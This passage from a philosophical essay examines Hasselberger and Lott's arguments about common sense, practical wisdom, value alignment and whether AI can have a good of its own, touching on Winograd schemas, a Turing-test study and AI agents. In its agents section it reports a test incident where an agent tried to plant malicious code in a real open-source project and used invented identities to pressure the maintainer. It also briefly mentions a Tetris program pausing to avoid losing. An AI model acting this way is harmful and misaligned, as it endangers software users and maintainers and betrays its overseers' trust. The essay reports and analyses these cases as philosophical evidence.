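Haugeland (1945–2010) was an American philosopher who studied with Dreyfus at Berkeley and wrote about AI and Heidegger. Hasselberger borrows an example from him: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could refer to the bathtub. Many people don't notice this ambiguity, because they know why someone would put a wet raincoat in a bathtub and can't think why anyone would put a dry one in a wet bathtub. Language models now interpret the sentence as easily as Dreyfus's sentence about the idea in the pen.

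Haugeland made a stronger claim, which he called existential holism. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that, for Haugeland, some of what people say makes sense only to someone whose sense of self can grow or shrink with what happens to her, as it does in guilt, shame or embarrassment. A translator who puts an embarrassing anecdote into German has to understand what was embarrassing about it. Haugeland concluded that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Hasselberger agrees, arguing that nothing can matter to AI because it lacks concern for its own existence and the sense of having a life to lead.

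Translation programs now handle embarrassing anecdotes tolerably well, although as far as anyone knows they don't feel embarrassment. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, offers a way to defend Haugeland anyway. He uses Heidegger to argue that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, and he criticizes "additive" theories, which treat them as additions to an understanding that could exist without them. If he is right, a good translation doesn't show that the program understood the anecdote. Machine understanding could still be possible, however. A writer in Epoché Magazine (2023), who also draws on Heidegger and Haugeland, thinks that with enough time "we might make computers give a damn".

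Haugeland is the main link between the 2021 essay and the older critique. Hasselberger quotes him and Wittgenstein, but he names neither Dreyfus nor Heidegger. He doesn't name Polanyi either, although he writes that he knows the facts about his mug "tacitly".

### The omelet-maker in the burning house

In their 2023 paper, Hasselberger and Lott ask what people mean by "human-level intelligence", setting aside when, how or whether anyone could build it. They accept that a machine may work differently from a person. For example, a network may recognize faces by a completely different process from ours, as long as it can do the same sort of intelligent things.

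Hasselberger and Lott first reject what they call the Swiss Army Knife model, the view that human-level intelligence is a large enough collection of skills. The model is tempting because Garry Kasparov, after losing to Deep Blue, could still do many things the machine could not, such as make a sandwich, write a book and speak out against authoritarianism in Russia. Other writers had already rejected the model, including the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who argued that a "multi-specialist" gets stuck on the first problem outside its specialities and that general intelligence also requires common sense and creativity. Hasselberger and Lott agree, but they find "common sense" and "creativity" nearly as vague as "intelligence", so they look at what people do when they act intelligently.

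A woman making an omelet knows that this is what she is doing. She chooses means that work, so she doesn't fry nine-volt batteries, and means that suit the situation, so she doesn't sell her wedding ring to buy eggs. She can tell roughly how the omelet is coming along. She also has some answer, even if she hasn't put it into words, to the question "why are you doing that?" The question comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, a student and translator of Wittgenstein, who used it in *Intention* (1957) to distinguish what people do intentionally from what merely happens to them. The answer has to explain why she is making an omelet now, and not only why people make omelets, for example that it is breakfast time, she is hungry and she has eggs.

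Hasselberger and Lott distinguish efficient task-completion from intelligent engagement in activity. Efficient task-completion is doing well at a narrowly defined task, judged apart from its setting. Intelligent engagement is judging well when, where, how and why to do something, given everything else that matters. Someone who makes one excellent omelet after another and sets them all aside, with no idea why, is good only at efficient task-completion. The same is true of someone who knows what omelets are for and makes them well, but keeps cooking while the fire alarm sounds and the house burns down. Intelligent engagement requires holistic practical awareness, the ability to grasp what a situation calls for in the light of one's life as a whole.

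Shanahan and others describe common sense as a kind of everyday physics and psychology that lets people predict what will happen. The man making an omelet in a burning house could be good at both. He may know how fire spreads and expect the roof to fall in, and still not see that the fire matters more than the omelet.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, has a similar limitation. It would keep playing Go well if the venue were on fire, and it can't tell when to play gently, such as against a child who is learning the game. It wasn't built to notice fires, and an engineer could connect it to a smoke detector, but the detector wouldn't help when a friend comes in crying. An engineer who added a device for each case would also need a way to determine which device should take over and when, which is the integration the Swiss Army knife lacks. This difficulty resembles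 Dreyfus's regress of rules. It is a good argument against assembling common sense from separate parts, but it doesn't apply so clearly to a single network trained on a wide range of human activity.

Another of Hasselberger and Lott's examples, a program that learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game, is weaker. They take it to show that the program didn't grasp the point of playing, but it may just show that the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

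Hasselberger and Lott argue that a person's situation also extends beyond their immediate surroundings. A dinner guest can say "I'm teaching kindergarten" with no children present, because people are always doing many things that continue over long periods, such as raising a child, saving for retirement or grieving. Whether now is a good time for someone to walk in the park with their grandmother depends on the weather, but also on what she means to them and on everything else they are trying to do.

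### Wisdom and value alignment

If common sense includes judging what matters, it is hard to separate from practical wisdom. Hasselberger and Lott think the two differ in degree, and quote Coleridge, who called wisdom common sense "in an uncommon degree". If so, researchers who aim at human-level AI would really be trying to build wise machines.

This affects value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had divided it into a technical question about how to encode values and a normative question about which values to choose. Hasselberger and Lott reject the idea that engineers could first build a human-level intelligence with no particular values and then add the right ones. They argue that nobody could act intelligently without some sense of better and worse, because they would have no reason, for example,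 to stop cooking when the house catches fire. Their objection to this additive theory of values resembles Lemelin's objection to an additive theory of care.

They also distinguish having a value from operating according to one. A car that beeps until the passengers buckle up reflects its designers' concern for safety, but it does not care about the passengers. Likewise, an obsessive who can't stop making omelets doesn't value omelets, because valuing something in the human way includes knowing how it compares with other things that matter. By this standard, game-playing programs and other special-purpose systems have no values, good or bad.

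The argument against adding values later is sound, but it shows less than the talk of wisdom suggests. A burglar who smells smoke, drops the silver and runs has judged well what matters most to him. His values are bad but intelligible, and the paper argues only that practical intelligence presupposes "a certain range of intelligible values". A machine could therefore have a good deal of human common sense and still be dangerous, and engineers would still have to decide which values it should have. They could not start from nothing, because a machine with that much common sense would already value some things over others.

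### Comparison with Dreyfus

Hasselberger and Lott cite Dreyfus once, in a footnote where they credit him and John McCarthy with recognizing early that common sense was a problem for AI. Haugeland also appears only in the notes. They do not cite Heidegger, Polanyi or Wittgenstein, although the paper appeared in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*. They draw much more on Anscombe and on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom.

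| | *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus) | 2021 essay (The New Atlantis) | 2023 paper (Hasselberger and Lott) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Rule-based AI | Deep learning, and Larson's reliance on abduction | Thin definitions of human-level intelligence |
| What is missing | A situation that needs and concerns have already organized | Thick concepts, and caring about one's own life | Intelligent engagement and holistic practical awareness |
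| Role of the body | Essential | Part of what thick concepts grow out of | Human agency is embodied; whether a machine needs a body is left open |
| Awareness of reasons | Skilled action does not require it | Not a separate topic, though people know why love and betrayal matter | Essential: the agent has some answer to "why?", perhaps a tacit one |
| Is human-level AI impossible? | For a digital computer programmed with rules, yes; for an artificial body sufficiently like ours, no | Not shown to be; nobody yet knows how to do it | No stand |

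The row on reasons continues Hasselberger's 2017 quarrel with Dreyfus, who wrote in the introduction to the 1992 edition that experts generally can't access any information that explains their ability. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a grandmaster may not know how she found the right move and still know that she is playing to win a tournament. Anscombe's question concerns only the second kind of knowledge. The views still conflict if Dreyfus means that an absorbed expert has no grasp, even a tacit one, of her purpose.

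The row on the body shows a bigger change. Dreyfus held that the question whether AI is possible "boils down to" whether there can be an artificial embodied agent. Hasselberger and Lott ask at the end of their paper whether common sense requires a body, or feelings, but don't answer. This makes their position easier to defend, but it leaves them without Dreyfus's explanation that a computer fails to see what matters because it has no body and needs nothing. They describe the failure in more detail but don't say what causes it.

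### Tacit knowledge from examples

Much of this critique concerns tacit knowledge, an area where deep learning has done especially well. The economist David Autor named Polanyi's observation "Polanyi's paradox" in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He thought it explained much of the history of automation, since programmers can't write rules for a skill that nobody can put into words. Machines that learn from human examples offer a way round this problem, because they infer rules that people follow without understanding them. But Autor thought tasks requiring common sense remained an immense challenge.

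In "Polanyi's Revenge", a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati argued that learning from examples had become too popular. He granted that it had succeeded with faces and voices, where people have no explicit theory to give the machine. But researchers now wanted machines to learn even what people could tell them. One team had a system learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples instead of giving it the puzzle's simple rules. Kambhampati wanted more explicit knowledge in AI, whereas Hasselberger thinks explicit knowledge misses most of common sense.

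Some of Polanyi's followers welcome neural networks. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, calls recent AI a "strong validation" of Polanyi's account of how people know things. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, also recalls Dreyfus's claim that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody can spell out as explicit instructions. Dreyfus seems to have been right that driving relies on such skills but wrong that computers could never drive. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and their makers train them on large amounts of driving data instead of writing out everything a driver knows.

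So Hasselberger can't argue that machines lack common sense just because common sense is tacit. He has to argue that knowing what matters is more than matching patterns. This could be a prediction that systems which learn patterns will make mistakes when those patterns don't track what matters. Kambhampati describes an approved melanoma detector that could easily be misled by surgical markings on the skin beside harmless moles, presumably because such markings had often appeared with melanomas in its training images. A dermatologist knows that the ink is not part of the disease. But engineers can reduce such errors with more varied examples, and language models have since passed many tests of common sense that once looked out of reach.

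Hasselberger could also mean that no behaviour, however good, would be enough if nothing mattered to the machine. Haugeland's remark suggests this reading, but it fits badly with the standard in the 2023 paper, which is whether a machine can perform the same sort of intelligent activities as a person, whatever its mechanism. A machine that reliably stopped cooking for a fire, a crying friend and a knock from the police would seem to meet that standard. Hasselberger and Lott could reply that the machine doesn't engage in activities at all, because they use "activities" for the parts of a life that someone is leading. On that reading, part of what they mean by human-level intelligence is having a life, which a machine couldn't acquire just by performing better.

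## 2024–2026: Life, care and the test of language models and agents

In 2023, Hasselberger and Lott did not explain why a machine would fail to see what matters. They have since looked for an explanation in the Aristotelian idea that a living thing has ends of its own.

### Why a mere tool could not be AGI

Hasselberger and Lott argue in *Why AGI could not be (just) a tool* (2024) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's, could not be merely the wonderful tool many people hope for. In their view, anything with such broad intelligence would be able to live a life of its own, pursuing its own purposes and ranking its goals against each other. They conclude that it would therefore be more than a tool, however helpful it turned out to be.

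Few people will deny that something with a life of its own is more than a tool. A plumber, for example, is useful to her customers but is not their tool. Slave owners used people as tools, but this treatment did not make those people tools.

The link between general intelligence and leading a life is harder to establish. The 2023 paper supports part of it, since anyone who knows when to stop cooking must be able to rank cooking against other things. But the goals being ranked need not be one's own. A company could give an assistant a detailed ranking of its customers' interests, and the assistant might switch sensibly to more urgent jobs without wanting anything for itself. To rule this out, Hasselberger and Lott have to explain what makes a purpose someone's own. The purpose's origin can't be the whole explanation, because people get many of their purposes from evolution and upbringing.

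If they are right, success would also create a moral problem. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that if AI systems are persons, trying to control and align them may be ethically untenable. Companies that wanted a useful AGI might then have no right to use it as planned.

### The car and the camel

In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) say more about what it is to have ends of one's own. They ask whether a person can be friends with a chatbot such as Replika, a companion app with an estimated 25 million users. The usual reason for saying no is that the chatbot doesn't care about its user. Defenders of these relationships reply that affection can go one way. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker describes an "e-friendship" in which only the human feels affection. Lott and Hasselberger agree that chatbots don't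 care about anyone, but argue that the user can't be a friend to the chatbot either.

They start by observing that friends care about each other's good for its own sake. A heartless vet might treat animals excellently for the money and harm them if that paid better, and nobody who discovered this attitude in a friend would still call her a friend. They then argue that it makes sense to care about a thing's good for its own sake only if the thing has a good of its own. They conclude that, because a chatbot has no such good, nobody who understands what a chatbot is can be its friend.

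Their account of "a good of its own" depends on comparing a car with a camel. Both have parts with functions, and things can be good or bad for both, as sand in the fuel line is bad for a car and cyanide is bad for a camel. A rock is different, because breaking it in two harms nothing and just leaves two rocks. But nobody can understand why a car's parts fit together as they do without knowing what people want cars for. A vet can understand a camel's heart without knowing that people ride camels, because the heart serves the camel's own life. Human purposes define what counts as good condition for a car, whereas a camel's health is what its own eating, drinking and breathing sustain.

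Lott and Hasselberger consider an apparent counterexample, car collectors who refuse to drive the cars they look after. They answer that such a collector cares about the car's lines or its place in history, which have no essential connection with the car's good. Rust might make a lovely pattern and still be bad for the car. If someone said he had no interest in design, history or transport and maintained the car purely for its own sake, his listeners would wonder whether he thought it was alive. They compare him to a man who says he is terrified of a water bottle but finds nothing dangerous about it, and whose state is hard to see as fear even though his heart may be racing.

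On their view, a user who knows that a chatbot has no life cannot care about it as a friend would, although a user who mistakenly thinks it has one can. Their claim is therefore stronger than advice against befriending chatbots.

### Lamentbot

An obvious reply is that Replika's users love a character, not a piece of software. Lott and Hasselberger answer with an imaginary chatbot called Lamentbot, trained on Job, Dostoyevsky and contemporary memoirs so that therapists can practise with a character in despair. The character is miserable when the software works properly, and a virus that made the character cheerful would break the program. So "what is good for the chatbot" can mean what is good for the software or what is good for the character, and a user who says she wants the best for her Replika presumably means the character.

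Lott and Hasselberger reply that the character is a tool as well, because its makers shape its personality to serve users' needs. In early 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, switched off the app's erotic roleplay, and one user wrote that it was "like losing a best friend". On Lott and Hasselberger's view, users could sensibly be upset about what they had lost, but not worried that the change had hurt the chatbot.

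This reply is weaker than the example. People have bred dogs to be gentle companions, yet Lott and Hasselberger accept that a dog can be a friend because it is a living being. So a thing made for a purpose can still have a good of its own. They make a stronger argument in a footnote on Harry Potter, where they say that a fictional character's good is itself fictional. Lamentbot's character suffers only within a fiction, as people in novels do, so nobody is actually suffering.

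But that is true only if the system feels nothing. If it could suffer, its suffering would be bad for it, whatever its makers built it for. Lott and Hasselberger think that current chatbots have no feelings, and their argument relies on this more than their talk of tools suggests.

They conclude that the idea of a technological cure for loneliness is confused, since anything that could be a real friend would not be a mere tool. They also worry that a companion that never needs anything gives its user no practice in patience or self-sacrifice. In *Will Algorithms Win Medals of Honor?*, Hasselberger (2024) similarly worries that soldiers' courage, loyalty and practical wisdom may suffer as AI takes over military work. That article concerns AI's effects on people and adds little to the argument about what machines lack.

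### Caring and having a good

Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn, meaning that nothing matters to them. Lott and Hasselberger ask whether anything can be good or bad for a machine. Their Aristotelian version covers more creatures, because a camel can thrive or sicken even though it presumably lacks the sense of self, open to injury by shame, that Haugeland's speaker needs. Their version also suggests that things matter to an animal because it has to keep itself alive, which makes some things good for it and others not. This is close to what Dreyfus said about bodies and needs.

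But a thing can have a good without caring about it. Drought is bad for an oak tree, whatever people want from oaks, yet the oak doesn't care. Having a good of one's own may be necessary for caring, but it isn't enough. Lott and Hasselberger also don't show that having a good of one's own is necessary for following *Othello* or noticing that the house is on fire. The camel example helps to explain why nobody can be a chatbot's friend, but it gives much less support to Haugeland's claim that a machine which doesn't care can't understand what people say.

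### Ambiguous sentences

AI researchers have turned sentences like Haugeland's, about the wet raincoat, into a test. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences that he called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, or because "it" is too small. Changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone isn't enough to tell which is meant.

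Kocijan, Davis and colleagues reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that by 2019 several language models with extra training on Winograd schemas had scored above 90%. Some researchers suspected that the models were exploiting associations between words. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore collected about 44,000 new problems for a test called WinoGrande (2019) and tested models on those whose answers such associations did not give away. The best models at the time got between 59% and 79% right, while people got 94%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on this test in 2023, and as of 2026 such sentences are no longer a serious obstacle for the leading models.

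These results count against Hasselberger's 2021 doubt, taken from Larson, that deep learning could make much progress with common sense. They have less bearing on the 2023 distinction, because the test measures efficient task-completion. To interpret the raincoat sentence, a model needs a good deal of everyday knowledge about coats and bathtubs, but it doesn't have to decide whether anything is worth doing.

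### Five minutes with a stranger

Conversation seems a better test of Hasselberger's view, since he argued in *The New Atlantis* that a proper Turing test is hard to pass because conversation is open-ended. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the standard version, in which the judge talks to the person and the machine at the same time. They recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each.

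When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a certain persona, judges picked it as the human over the real person in 73% of its games. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, was picked in 56%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked in 36% and Llama 3.1 in 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was picked in 23%, which suggests that most judges weren't just guessing.

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. It is uncomfortably like Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian teenager. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model has to seem more human than the actual person in the same game. That is a fair answer to the charge that the judges were gullible, but I still worry that a few terse replies leave little room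 for mistakes, and the median game had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games or expert judges might be harder for a machine. But models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and Hasselberger's own example was a short chat that began in an elevator and ended down the hall.

The judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Many relied on a feeling they couldn't explain. One judge, who was 87% confident, wrote, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes," but A was GPT-4.5. The judges seem to have used tacit knowledge, as Wittgenstein's good judges of feeling do, and the model had learned enough of the signs they relied on to mislead them.

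So a model can hold a casual conversation, which takes some judgment about what to say next. But the test can't show that the conversation mattered to the model. Jones and Bergen describe the test as one of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

### Agents at work

By 2026 language models also work as agents that run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such work is hard to describe as task-completion in the narrow sense of 2023. Hasselberger and Lott had observed that people often have to work out what counts as success as they go, for example when they host a good party or write an excellent paper. "Make this program easier to use" is such a request. An agent that handles it well has to choose among many skills and abandon plans that aren't working, which is much of what the Swiss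 Army Knife model left out.

The agent doesn't have to decide whether the program is worth improving, or whether it should be doing something else today. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is relevant to that sort of judgment. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that problems arose in tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that were not on sale. In the most serious case, according to the institute's statement as quoted by Pinsent Masons, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

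In October 2026 the institute reported that the model behind the attack, Mythos 5, often called such attacks harmful when researchers asked it about them separately.

This fits the distinction between completing a task and judging what matters. The man who keeps making his omelet in the burning house may be able to explain, if asked, that fires are dangerous. Hasselberger and Lott look for practical understanding in what a person notices and does. By that standard, the model's correct answers are weak evidence of understanding if they don't affect what it does.

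There are other ways to read the incident. People also do things they know are wrong, and nobody concludes that they don't understand harm. The model may not have believed that the target was real. Or it may have judged competently but with bad priorities, like the burglar who drops the silver when he smells smoke. Better training might also close the gap between what a model says and what it does. The gap would then be a fault in particular models rather than a limit on machines.

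### Do language models understand?

The philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would not be troubled by such failures. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they argue that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions and understand what they say. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and insist that these are literally true. They then argue that answering requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and action requires intention, so ChatGPT must have these too. When critics object that models lack something, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever reply either that models have it or that understanding doesn't require it. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

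A similar exchange about bodies took place in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous about the claim that AGI already exists. Defenders of the claim had pointed out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. One participant objected that the point of a body is to get feedback from one's surroundings and adapt to it. AI agents now do this whenever they run a program, read the error message and try again. The Hawking example does not answer Dreyfus, however, since Hawking had a body that could be hungry or in pain. The alien is a better example because it is hard to say what it would need.

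In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid sided with Dreyfus. They looked at language models and at hybrid AI, which combines learning with written rules, and concluded that such systems only imitate the abilities Dreyfus said computers lacked. A self-driving car that hits a pole instead of a person seems to reason ethically but only does what its designers built into it. They argue that machines predict what they should do without knowing what they are doing, and that developers can't give a machine creativity because they can't put into words how creativity works.

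Much of this is weaker than Dreyfus's own case. Deep learning doesn't require developers to put an ability into words, and "it only predicts" describes a mechanism that may or may not be enough for understanding. Schuering and Schmid admit that people may also just apply moral rules they were taught, but suggest that people, unlike language models, can reinterpret those rules when something new comes up. That is a good place to look for a difference, but experiments can test for it and better models might remove it.

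Cappelen and Dever's argument is more careful, but it depends heavily on its first step, that ChatGPT answers questions. A recorded railway timetable also answers questions in a sense, and nobody credits it with beliefs. Cappelen and Dever need ChatGPT to answer in the full sense, which their opponents dispute. Hasselberger and Lott likewise think that having one mental capacity requires having others, but they include among these the capacity to rank one's pursuits as parts of a life. They can therefore argue in the opposite direction that if a model has no pursuits to rank, it doesn't value or intend anything as people do, and perhaps doesn't fully answer questions either. The two sides disagree largely about whether it is more obvious that the model has no life or that it answers questions.

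### Activities and lives

Hasselberger and Lott may not be entitled to that inference. In 2023 they judged machines by the activities they can perform, regardless of "material constitution", but the later papers seem to set a standard that performance alone can't meet. Suppose a machine ran a household for ten years as sensibly as any person could, and stopped whatever it was doing to respond to a fire or a crying friend. It would have a strong claim to human-level intelligence by the 2023 standard, but would only be a very good appliance by the standard of the car and the camel.

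Some of this conflict is only apparent, because a machine could be highly intelligent and still not be a possible friend. But *Why AGI could not be (just) a tool* connects general intelligence with leading a life, so part of the conflict remains.

The best reply is that leading a life is something one does, whatever one is made of. An observer could look for it in a machine's conduct over several years. If the machine takes up pursuits that nobody assigned to it, gives some of them up because others matter more, and changes its mind about its aims, it is leading a life in the sense that the 2024 argument requires. The later papers would then be applying the 2023 standard to a longer stretch of behaviour, which also fits the 2023 paper's own use of "activities" for the parts of an unfolding life.

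The reply implies that a manufactured thing could come to have ends of its own, and that the fact that people had built it wouldn't be enough to rule this out. Lott and Hasselberger leave room for this possibility. They limit their claim to existing chatbots and say in a note that they haven't settled whether only living things have a good of their own. They could avoid the implication by insisting that only organisms lead lives, but that would make a machine with human-level intelligence impossible by definition, and in 2023 they deliberately took no stand on whether one was possible.

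On the more generous reading, today's agents still fall short. An agent that finishes a day's programming has pursued a goal persistently, but somebody else chose the goal, and the agent has no preference about what it does next. The attack on the open-source project is a harder case, because nobody asked for it. Presumably the agent attacked to complete its test. If so, it found an appalling means by itself, but somebody else had still set the goal.
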